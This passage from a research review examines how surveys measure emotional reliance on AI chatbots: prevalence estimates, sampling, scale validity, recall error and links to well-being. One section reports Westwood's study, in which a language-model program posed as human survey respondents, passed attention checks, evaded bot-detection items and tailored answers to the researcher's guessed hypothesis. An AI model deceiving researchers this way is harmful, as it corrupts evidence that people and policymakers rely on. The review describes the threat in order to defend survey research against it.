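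Figures from other surveys range from 4% to about 70%. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults for the Oxford Internet Institute. In the US, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", while Pew Research Center (2026) found that 10% of all adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

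Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Pew found that 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, as Silberling (2026) reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*. Kirk and colleagues write that as many as 70% of US teenagers use AI companions, citing *Talk, Trust and Trade-Offs*, a 2025 report from the non-profit Common Sense Media.

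| Survey | What it asked about | Time window and date | Population | Sampling method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (AISI) | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | Past year; April–June 2025 | 2,028 UK adults | Opt-in panel, matched on age, gender and race; people joining a trial | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | "Personal and emotional support", at least occasionally | No stated window; December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults | Opt-in panel, matched on age, gender and region | 31% of weekly chatbot users, or about 21% of the sample |
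| Elon University | Any of seven uses, from entertainment to romantic chat | Past six months; May 2026 | 4,031 internet-using US adults | Opt-in panel, matched and weighted | 27% |
| Pew Research Center, adults | Whether people "ever use" chatbots for each purpose | No stated window; February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Probability panel | 10% for emotional support or advice; 4% for companionship |
| Pew, teenagers, as reported by Silberling | Emotional support or advice | Published February 2026 | US teenagers | Probability panel, reached through parents | 12% |
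| Common Sense Media | Use of AI companions | Ever; published 2025 | US teenagers | National sample | About 70% |

Company logs do not rely on people's memories, but they usually count conversations rather than people, so their percentages cannot be compared with those in the table.

### What counts as emotional use

Most of the gap between the two US adult surveys comes from what the researchers counted. Elon asked people who used AI chatbots whether they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes:

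- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- asking for advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings or things on their mind
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat

Respondents needed to report only one qualifying use to count as companion users. Entertainment was by far the most common, reported by 66% of those who qualified. Someone who had only asked ChatGPT for limericks would therefore count. When asked to describe their relationship with AI, one person in this group called it a tool and wrote, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me."

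The individual answers are more useful than the total. Of the companion users, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, 32% had discussed their feelings and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Since companion users were 27% of internet-using adults, these shares come to about 10%, 9% and 5% of all internet-using adults. These figures are close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, although the two organisations used different panels and slightly different questions. Pew also found that 25% of adults used chatbots for fun or entertainment. If it had counted that as companionship, its total would have been at least 25%, and the two surveys would have appeared to agree.

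A news release from Elon University (2026) nevertheless describes the 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, but the full report acknowledges that some of these people may be "fooling around" for the novelty.

Estimates can depend just as much on how often people must use chatbots for support to be counted. Enock and Margetts asked people how much they used chatbots for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 12% answered "very often", 19% "occasionally", 24% "very rarely" and 45% "never". The published 31% combines the first two answers, and adding "very rarely" would raise it to 55%. As a share of the whole sample, the result would be 8% counting only "very often", 21% adding "occasionally" and 37% adding "very rarely". These figures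 don't count any support use among people who used chatbots less than weekly.

AISI's survey counted anyone who had done so even once in the past year, so its 33% is more comparable to the 37% than to the 21%. This suggests that the two UK surveys agree more closely than their headline figures do. But their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because both surveys used Prolific and could share the same bias.

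The time window has a clearer effect in surveys of particular products. Pew found in February 2026 that 44% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT and 3% had ever used Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters. About a week later, Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026) asked only about the past week and found 31% and 1%. Both organisations used probability panels, so the difference probably comes more from the window than from the sample. The results also show that narrowing the window can reduce the figure for a rare activity by a larger proportion than the figure for a common one.

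Surveys also use "ever" in different ways. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33% of adults had. In 2026, it asked whether they ever use one, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so use may have risen by more than 16 percentage points. Growth in use cannot explain AISI's high figure, because its survey came before the other adult surveys in the table.

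A single survey cannot measure growth. The press release for Enock and Margetts's survey is headlined *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, but they questioned people only once, in December 2025. In their report, they present the results as a baseline for measuring later changes.

### Companion apps and teenagers

Survey estimates of AI companion use vary especially widely, partly because people disagree about what counts as a companion. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a companion app at least once, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Pew's 3% figure for Character.ai covers only one app, but other apps seem unlikely to account for most of the difference. Some of Verasight's respondents may have been thinking of general assistants such as Copilot, which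 Microsoft has marketed as an AI companion.

UK estimates also differ widely. Enock and Margetts found that 20.2% of their sample had interacted with an AI companion, giving Replika and Character.ai as examples. In AISI's survey, about 1.7% had used a dedicated companion for emotional or social purposes in the past year. The surveys drew on the same panel within about eight months of each other. Some of the gap must come from the wording, since nearly a third of the companion users in Enock and Margetts's sample had tried one only once or twice, perhaps out of curiosity and perhaps more than a year before. Asking about a list of named products, and separately about why people used them, would leave less room for interpretation.

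Wording probably also explains much of the difference between the teenage figures. Common Sense Media's 70% includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, whereas Pew's 12% counts those who used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A teenager who once talked to a chatbot playing Napoleon could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Pew's figure is therefore the better guide to how many teenagers seek comfort from chatbots, while Common Sense Media's is more relevant to how many have tried products built for companionship.

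Young adults are more likely than either teenagers or older adults to report using chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a rate for this group that is twice the adult average. Enock and Margetts found a similar pattern among weekly chatbot users, with the odds falling by about 26% for each extra decade of age. Men had about 32% lower odds than women of using chatbots for personal support, but 51% higher odds of using them for role-play. A survey that combines the two activities could miss both differences.

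### Use is not reliance

None of these headline figures measures emotional reliance, but some of Elon's questions come much closer than the 27% figure does. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of companion users said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6% of internet-using adults. Eleven per cent of companion users, or about 3% of internet-using adults, would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. Missing something a lot is milder than distress, however, and people may misjudge how they would react to losing it.

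Pew asked chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt their relationships with other people. Most (72%) saw no effect, 13% thought they helped and 15% thought they hurt. These are users' own guesses about cause and effect, and even a perfectly representative sample would not make them accurate. The answers do suggest that most users don't think chatbots compete with their friendships.

### Probability samples and opt-in panels

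Pew uses a probability sample and most of the other surveys do not, which affects how far their results apply to the public. In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, and invite them, so nobody can volunteer. Pew interviews some people by telephone, so its panel also includes adults who are rarely or never online. Many people refuse the invitation, which can still bias the results, but those who accept did not join because they were looking for online surveys.

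Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, and researchers select or weight them to match the census. This assumes that panel members resemble other people of the same age, gender and race. The assumption works less well for questions about chatbots than it might for questions about breakfast, because people who are comfortable with technology are drawn both to websites that pay for online tasks and to AI.

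The Oxford survey's sample, for example, matched the country on age, gender and region, but its members were not typical in how they used AI. In the sample, 92.7% had used a large language model and about 68% did so at least weekly, compared with 58% and 35% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. The sample was also well educated and confident with computers: 58.9% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

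A rough correction is possible. If 31% of weekly users seek emotional support at least occasionally, and 35% of the public are weekly users, the share of the public is

0.31 × 0.35 ≈ 0.11, or 11%

The 11% figure is about half the 21% found in the sample. It is only an illustration, because the calculation assumes that weekly users on Prolific resemble weekly users elsewhere and leaves out people who use chatbots less often. AISI's 33% probably needs a downward correction too, since its participants came from the same panel and had also agreed to a month of chatbot conversations.

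More elaborate weighting helps only if it includes the right characteristics. Elon's survey used a panel run by the polling firm YouGov. YouGov matched people on education, age, gender and race, then weighted them by region, home ownership and presidential vote, among other things. The census doesn't ask about enthusiasm for AI, so weighting to census data can't directly correct for differences in enthusiasm. Researchers could ask opt-in respondents how often they use chatbots and weight the sample to match the usage found in a probability survey.

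Elon also reports a margin of error of 3.68 points, but this applies to the 1,000 companion users who answered the full questionnaire. The 27% comes from all 4,031 people, and the simple formula gives it a margin of about 1.4 points. As with AISI's survey, neither margin accounts for who joined the panel.

Pew's 10% is the most dependable estimate of how many US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The UK surveys are good evidence that this use is common among people who use AI a lot, but much weaker evidence of how common it is in the wider public.

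### Careless and false answers

Some people on paid panels click through surveys without reading them, and some give false answers to qualify for more. Researchers have found that this is a particular problem among young respondents. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, Pew, 2024) describes an opt-in survey in which 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which hardly anyone has.

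False answers distort estimates of rare behaviours most. Suppose that 3% of respondents answer yes to everything. If the true prevalence of a behaviour is 30%, the survey estimate would be about 32%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true prevalence is 1%, the estimate would be about 4%, four times the true figure. The estimates for daily emotional use and romantic chat, which are the most relevant to dependence, are therefore more vulnerable to this error than the broad totals.

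Young people report the most emotional use, but they also give more false answers in opt-in surveys, which could explain part of the age difference in those surveys. Pew found a clear age difference in its probability panel too, so false answers are unlikely to explain all of it.

Attention checks remove some careless respondents, and AISI's trial had a further safeguard because participants had to do more than fill in a questionnaire. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 98.4% completed at least one session with the chatbot, so few can have answered the questions for a quick payment and left. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that polls Americans on AI use with Ipsos, includes an invented AI service in its list of products. Before delivering the data, Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it. This is a good test for a survey of chatbot use, but outsiders cannot see how many people failed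 it.

### Respondents that are language models

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that a language model could pass the attention checks that surveys use to catch inattentive people. He built a program that took surveys on its own, keeping to an assigned age, education and background and remembering its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also avoided detection on questions meant to expose machines, which are easy for a language model but hard for most people.

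Westwood found that such a program could work out what a researcher hoped to find and give matching answers. This is a particular concern for surveys of emotional reliance, where the hypothesis is usually easy to guess. A program that reported loneliness, daily chatbot use and a sense of loss would look like a valuable respondent.

His experiment showed that the fraud is possible but did not measure how common it is. It tested only whether the answers looked human, and a fraudster also has to open accounts, get past a panel's identity checks and collect the payments. However, those obstacles do not stop a genuine panel member who passes the identity check and then lets a chatbot fill in the questionnaire.

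Recruiting people by address makes it much harder for fraudsters to enter large numbers of invented respondents, because they cannot choose to be invited. It is less effective against real panel members who delegate their answers. Interviewing a small part of the sample by telephone or face to face would help with this problem, because researchers could compare the results with those from the online questionnaires. These interviews cost more, and people may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they confide in a chatbot.

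Comparing different panels is an easier check. Elon's opt-in survey and Pew's probability survey both found that around 10% of people use chatbots for personal or emotional advice, which would be surprising if many of the respondents in either survey were fake. This agreement is weaker evidence about rarer behaviours, where a few dozen false answers could change the result and there is often no probability survey for comparison.

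## How far people's answers can be trusted

Even genuine, attentive respondents can give misleading answers. They may misremember how often they use a chatbot, or feel too embarrassed to say. Accurate answers can also mislead if researchers treat frequent use as a sign of emotional reliance, since someone who uses ChatGPT every day may be using it to write invoices.

### Remembering how much one uses a chatbot

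Most evidence on recall comes from older technologies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 results from studies that compared people's answers about digital media with records of their actual use. Reported and recorded use had a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean that they rose exactly in line with each other and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Questionnaires about problematic use had a correlation of only 0.25 with recorded use, but they aren't meant to measure hours, so this lower figure is weaker evidence that people's answers are inaccurate.

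Parry and colleagues found that some groups overestimated their use on average, others underestimated it, and few came close to the recorded figure. Researchers therefore can't correct a survey by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

These studies predate ChatGPT, and people may find chatbot use easier or harder to recall. Someone who opens a companion app every night probably knows it, but someone who, between two work tasks, asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with a sister may not remember this as emotional use. Because AISI asked about the past year, a respondent could also forget a single conversation from 10 months earlier, which would lower the estimate, or include one from 14 months earlier, which would raise it. People are less likely to make these mistakes about daily habits.

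Researchers have begun to collect both survey answers and usage records on chatbots. OpenAI has linked surveys to ChatGPT usage records, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, describes a randomised study that combined logs with participants' answers over several weeks. But there is no pooled figure for chatbots comparable to the 0.38, and many surveys still rely on memory alone. For example, in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) measured their main outcome, "Actual System Use", by asking 1,343 users in seven countries how often they used language models for emotional support.

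### What random error does to a correlation

Random mistakes can cancel out in an average, but they still weaken the apparent link between two measures. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, as opposed to random error. Suppose that the true correlation between chatbot use and emotional bonding is 0.30. If usage records were perfect and people's reports differed from them only through random error, a correlation of 0.38 between the two would imply a reliability of 0.38², or about 0.14, for the reports. One recent scale of emotional bonding has a reliability of about 0.91. A survey that used both would then find, on average,

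0.30 × √(0.14 × 0.91) ≈ 0.11

If the study used usage records instead of people's own reports, the measured correlation would be about 0.29. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and about 650 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.11. A survey of 200 people that found no significant link between reported use and bonding would therefore be weak evidence that no link exists.

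Researchers sometimes reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but this works only if the errors are random. If lonely people exaggerate their chatbot use and everyone else understates it, the measured link between loneliness and use will be too strong, and the correction will inflate it further.

### How researchers build a scale

A scale combines answers to several statements, called items, because any one answer may depend on odd wording or a passing mood. Building a good scale takes several steps, and many researchers have used scales without evidence that they work. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a review of studies of chatbots for mental wellbeing in which more than half of the survey instruments came with no evidence that they measure what they are supposed to (validity).

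For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) at Beijing Normal University first interviewed 52 people who had emotional interactions with AI. Of these, 35 described the relationship as romantic and 17 as a friendship. The researchers drew 48 themes from the interviews and turned them into 51 statements that kept close to the participants' own language. Three experts rated the statements for relevance and clarity, and the team dropped two.

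One expert objected to the statement "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me" because it combined two ideas, whether the AI is sincere and whether it is caring. The team rewrote it to stress sincerity. The final Chinese version keeps that emphasis, but the published English translation is "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me", almost the wording the expert had criticised. Researchers who use the scale in English may therefore measure something slightly different.

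The team then asked 673 Chinese chatbot users to rate the remaining 49 statements from 1 to 5. To find out which statements belonged together, they used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The assumption is that a shared cause, called a factor, lies behind each group. They ran the analysis on half of the 474 people who regarded their AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member, and kept 20 statements in four groups of five:

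- emotional realism, the sense that the bond is genuine and mutual
- separation anxiety
- emotional investment, such as confiding in the AI or comforting it
- romantic intimacy

They checked this structure on the other half. On a common index of fit, where 1 is the best score and researchers usually look for at least 0.90, the four-factor model scored 0.919 and a single-factor model scored 0.827. This is reasonable evidence that bonding has several parts, at least among young, mostly well-educated Chinese users who already felt some bond.

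Factor analysis can also fail to support a distinction that researchers expected. Amat-Lefort and colleagues wrote separate items on whether a chatbot understands feelings, shares them and seems human. Participants' answers to all three were so closely correlated that the team merged them into one factor, "Humanlikeness". Ibrahim and colleagues had good reason to count 14 human-like behaviours separately in their model test, but users may not experience all 14 as distinct.

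### Reliability and validity

The usual measure of a scale's reliability is Cronbach's alpha. For items with similar variances, it is roughly

α = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Chen and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.905 for their 20 items, which implies an average correlation of about 0.32. Five items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only 0.70. A high alpha can therefore come from a long scale as well as a coherent one. It also describes consistency within one sitting. Chen and colleagues surveyed people once, so they could not tell whether someone would score the same a month later.

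People's answers can also be consistent without measuring what researchers intended. To test a new scale's validity, researchers compare it with other measures that should be related to it. In the Beijing study, bonding scores correlated at 0.54 with an existing measure of anxious attachment to AI, at 0.44 with the share of people's interactions that were emotional, and at only 0.27 with the time they spent talking to the AI each day. A scale that measures bonding and not just heavy use should produce this pattern, although the usage figures were also self-reported.

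The team also found that people who saw their AI as a tool or assistant scored 2.23 out of 5 on average, those who saw it as a confidant scored 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or family member scored 4.17. The gaps are large, but even a fairly poor scale of emotional bonding would find them, since the participants had just described their own relationship with the AI. A harder test would be whether the score predicts how upset people become when they actually lose access.

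### What a high score would count

Emotional reliance, as defined at the start, requires either distress when the chatbot is absent or the loss of other support. People who meet neither condition could still agree with many of the survey items in current use.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) tested items from several existing scales on 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Some of those items appear below, along with two from the Beijing scale and a question from Elon University's survey.

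| Item | Used by | Who could agree without relying on a chatbot emotionally |
|---|---|---|
| "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI" | Chen and colleagues | Someone who treats it as a diary |
| "When the AI fails to understand me, it makes me angry or upset" | Chen and colleagues | Anyone who has tried to get a refund from a chatbot |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | Milton and colleagues | A student with an essay due in the morning |
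| "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" | Milton and colleagues | Someone who keeps generating silly stories at work |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | Elon University | Someone who values it but would soon adjust |

Chen and colleagues count the item about anger as a sign of separation anxiety because answers to it rose and fell with answers about losing the AI. That makes sense among people who already have a bond, but the item could mislead in a survey of the general public. None of their 20 items covers neglected friendships or difficulty stopping. The original pool included "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI", which comes closest to reliance, but the team dropped it during the factor analysis. They wanted a scale neutral about whether bonding is good or bad, so a high score isn't evidence of harm.

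Milton and colleagues found that 74 of their 290 participants agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots, but even these people tended to disagree with the items on the dependence scales. The median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the strongest disagreement, among both the 74 and everyone else. The median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4 among the 74 and 1 out of 4 among everyone else.

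The researchers concluded that current scales don't match how young adults understand dependence, partly because the scales borrow from ideas about substance addiction. The participants' written answers suggest a narrower explanation, which is that the emotional items may have worked properly and the mismatch may come from the broader meaning of "dependent". Participants who described being dependent mostly meant that they turned to chatbots for coursework, planning and decisions. One had "completely depended" on AI to pass a maths class. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT can truthfully say she is dependent on it but not emotionally dependent.

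If a survey asks people directly whether they feel dependent on AI, those who say yes would include many who don't rely on it emotionally. But feeling dependent and relying on AI emotionally can overlap. One participant who felt dependent described having to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and others used chatbots to sort through their emotions or to avoid bothering people.

Milton and colleagues also found that people who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week, but their sessions were about the same length. Some US state laws require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. If frequent use is a better sign of dependence than long sessions, surveys and laws based only on session length will miss much of it.

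### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists also disagree about what these scales should measure. The *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review that Dolan described considered neither attachment nor addiction proven, and both terms have strict definitions. *Human-AI attachment* explains that in research on human relationships, an attachment figure is both a safe haven, who offers comfort in distress, and a secure base, whose support gives a person the confidence to explore. People seek out this figure when upset and suffer when separated from them. The Beijing scale covers confiding in the AI when distressed and fearing separation from it, but not whether the AI makes people more confident in the rest of their lives.

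*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reserves the word "dependence" for cases of impaired control or harm to a person's functioning, so evidence of addiction has to show one of these. By this standard, someone can use a chatbot often and care about it a great deal without being dependent.

Researchers have not always distinguished attachment from addiction. One study covered by the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defined addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find difficult to end. Under that definition, evidence of a strong bond can easily be mistaken for evidence of addiction. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) questioned the whole idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Like Milton and colleagues, they worry that criteria taken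 from addiction research can make ordinary use look like an illness.

Some clinicians still think the concept of chatbot addiction is useful. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. They cite clinical observations in which heavy use may have reinforced harmful beliefs and, in rare cases, contributed to psychotic symptoms. These observations are a good reason to look for the danger, but they don't establish that addiction is the mechanism, because a chatbot could also reinforce a delusion in someone who could easily stop using the chatbot.

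These bonds are still worth measuring, because the distress people feel at losing a chatbot matters whatever psychologists call it. Human–chatbot interactions also have some of the features that researchers look for in close relationships. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, note that people and chatbots can influence each other and talk often about many subjects, and that people can find the chatbot's responses supportive. Researchers can use a scale to measure how strong such a bond is without classing it as a disorder.

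The most useful scales would separate closeness from harm. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale, developed in five studies with 1,259 people, that scores emotional closeness separately from using AI in place of human contact, so someone could score high on the first and low on the second. The editorial also proposes measuring how badly people cope when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, and hypothesizes that this inflexibility predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. Researchers could test this by surveying users before a companion app closes and again some months later.

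### Embarrassment and guesswork

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. Chen and colleagues saw this as a particular risk for their romantic and sexual items, one of which asks whether people start sexual conversations with the AI. Shame probably leads to underreporting in most surveys, but people could overreport their general use of AI, since a young professional, for example, may want to seem up to date.

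Some of the people researchers most want to reach may find disclosure especially hard. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought emotional support from AI. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. People who confide in a chatbot to avoid telling a friend may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer.

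Milton and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with an anonymous online questionnaire and neutral wording. They asked about both good and bad behaviours linked to dependence, and pointed out that some people are "dependent" on glasses. They also asked whether participants hid how much they used chatbots from family, friends or therapists. The median answer was 1 out of 4, the strongest disagreement, even among those who felt dependent. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who hide their use from their families may also hide it from researchers.

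Participants can also guess what a study is about and adjust their answers to fit. Before rating the bonding statements, everyone in the Beijing study had to say whether they saw their AI as a tool, an assistant, a confidant, a friend, a romantic partner or a family member. Anyone who had just chosen "romantic partner" had a reason to keep their later answers consistent with it.

Milton and colleagues also asked about dependence before presenting the scales. That order would normally make people who had called themselves dependent more likely to agree with the scale items. They mostly disagreed, so guesswork is unlikely to explain the mismatch between how they described themselves and how they answered the scales.

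### Links created by the questionnaire

When people answer every question in one sitting, two measures can appear related just because each person answered both in the same way. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others answer everything gloomily because they are having a bad day. If two scales measure unrelated things, but 30% of the variation in each comes from a general tendency to agree, the scales will have a correlation of 0.30.

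A habit of agreeing with statements may have raised some of the scores in the Beijing results. The team included statements worded in the opposite direction, such as "I feel no emotional connection with the AI", which can help to detect people who agree with everything. But these statements formed their own group in the factor analysis, apparently because of their wording, and the team removed them all. Agreeing with any of the remaining items raises the score, so people who tend to agree with statements will score higher.

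Bonding scores also correlated at 0.53 with "AI-related flourishing", which the team measured with statements such as "Interacting with this AI makes me feel more optimistic about the future". This is weak evidence that emotional bonds with AI are good for people, because on both scales participants rated their agreement with warm statements about the same chatbot, minutes apart. A questionnaire about people's lives in general, given on another day, would be a fairer test. Chen and colleagues described these results as exploratory.

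Random error makes real correlations look weaker, while habits of answering that affect more than one question can create false ones. A single survey may contain both problems, so its correlation could be too low or too high, and surveying more people won't show which.

### Other ways to measure reliance

Researchers can observe what people do instead of asking them how they feel. Kirk and colleagues, for example, recorded whether participants in their trial chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Observing behaviour avoids some of the problems of self-report, but the behaviour can still be hard to interpret, since some people say goodbye out of politeness.

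Repeated short questionnaires reduce errors of memory. A phone prompt might ask each evening whether someone had talked to a chatbot about their feelings that day. Averaging the answers also removes much of the random error. If one day's answer had a reliability of 0.40 as a guide to someone's usual behaviour, the average of seven would have a reliability of

7 × 0.40 / (1 + 6 × 0.40) ≈ 0.82

The calculation assumes that each day's errors are independent. Errors caused by embarrassment don't average out, because someone who hides their chatbot use on Monday will probably hide it on Tuesday. Daily questions may also lead people to notice how often they use a chatbot and cut back.

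Friends and relatives can report things that users miss or won't admit. Milton and colleagues collected accounts from people who knew someone they considered dependent on AI. One described a person who paused in every conversation to look up answers with AI, and another knew a parent who had asked a chatbot to plan their children's daily routine. But the people they described were not in the study, so the researchers couldn't compare these accounts with the users' own. A stronger design would recruit pairs, such as housemates, and question both. Even then, an observer is more likely to notice use in company, such as consulting ChatGPT at dinner, than private use, such as confiding in it late at night.

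Linking surveys to usage records addresses recall error most directly. Companies can do this with users' consent, or people can download their chat histories and donate them to researchers. But records of how often someone uses a chatbot don't measure how much it matters to them. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Reading the conversations would help to tell these apart, but people whose chats are more intimate may be less willing to share them.

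## Studies linking chatbot use to well-being

Surveys can also compare the well-being of people who use chatbots in different ways. This can show whether chatbot use is associated with well-being, but not how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. About 32% of those who used AI daily had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After the team adjusted for age, income and similar characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. People who used AI several times a day scored no worse than those who used it once a day, which is some evidence that symptoms do not simply increase with use. The team wrote that personal AI use might cause depressive symptoms, but that their results were equally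 consistent with depression leading to more AI use, or with neither causing the other.

### Companion users on Character.AI

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether people used AI for company, which Perlis and colleagues did not ask in their survey. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. The researchers recruited 1,131 US adults through Prolific who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Since all the participants used the app, the study compares people who use it for companionship with people who use it for other purposes, but can't show how either group differs from people who have never used it.

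Participants rated six statements about their well-being from 1 to 7. Three covered life satisfaction and mood, and the other three covered loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging. People who use a chatbot for company because they are lonely will therefore tend to score low, whatever effect the chatbot has on them.

Participants also reported how intensively they used chatbots, how comfortable they were telling chatbots personal things, and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. The team identified companionship use in three ways.

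| Measure of companionship use | How common it was | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose it as the main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 |
| Participant described the relationship in terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 |
| Share of donated conversations that a language model classed as companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 |

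The first two figures are differences in points on the seven-point scale, after adjustment for intensity of use, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app. (The study calls its coefficients standardised, but the other numbers in its models fit the original scale.) The third is based on a share of conversations, so its size isn't directly comparable.

For the third measure, 237 participants donated 4,664 conversations containing 464,687 messages. They exported their chats with a browser extension and could remove anything sensitive before donating them. One language model summarised each conversation and another sorted the summaries into companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity. The researchers tested whether donors with a larger share of companionship conversations reported lower well-being in the questionnaire. This measure is a useful check because it doesn't depend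 on how people describe their own use.

The chats are hard to interpret, however, because many people use Character.AI to make up stories. The models classified 80.3% of the donated conversations as involving emotional or social support. In one example from the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like part of a fantasy story than a request for comfort.

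Donors also had lower well-being and disclosed more to chatbots than other participants, but used them less intensively. The team statistically corrected for who donated, but based the correction only on age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, so it may not have removed the bias from the other differences.

### Self-disclosure and human ties

Greater comfort with disclosure went with lower well-being only among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. For a difference of one standard deviation in disclosure, a typical gap between participants, the model gives

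Other main reasons: +0.08 points

Companionship as the main reason: 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 points

The second estimate is based on about 133 people. When Zhang and colleagues instead used participants' descriptions to identify companionship, the corresponding difference between the groups was −0.11 and not statistically significant. The model based on donated chats did not produce an estimate.

Among the conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. This suggests that people disclose more because they are in distress, so those who disclose a lot would tend to have lower well-being even if talking to the chatbot helped them.

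In the revised version of their study, Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship use and well-being was about the same for people with fewer confidants as for everyone else, though people with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The estimated difference in the link was 0.07 points (p = 0.51), and a further test indicated that any difference was too small to matter by the standard the team had set. In the abstract of an early version, the team had written that the link between companionship use and low well-being was particularly strong among people without much human support.

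*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an account of the study from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that intense use among people with small social networks was correlated with poor well-being. In the study's own model, however, a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity was associated with well-being about 0.36 points higher among people with small networks and 0.14 points higher among people with large ones. This positive link may not reflect a benefit, because the intensity scale includes a question about whether people are proud of using chatbots, and the link disappeared in the analysis of donated chats.

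### Three explanations for the same link

Companion chatbots may lower people's well-being, for example by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Unhappy people may also be more likely to seek out companion chatbots (reverse causation). Or something else, such as a recent divorce or shyness, may both make people unhappy and lead them to chatbots (confounding). All three could be true at once.

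A small example shows how loneliness alone could produce a gap. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely. Lonely people have an average well-being of 4 out of 7 and everyone else averages 5, whether or not they use a companion. But 40% of lonely people use one, compared with 10% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 120 | 70 | (120 × 4 + 70 × 5) / 190 ≈ 4.37 |
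| Everyone else | 180 | 630 | (180 × 4 + 630 × 5) / 810 ≈ 4.78 |

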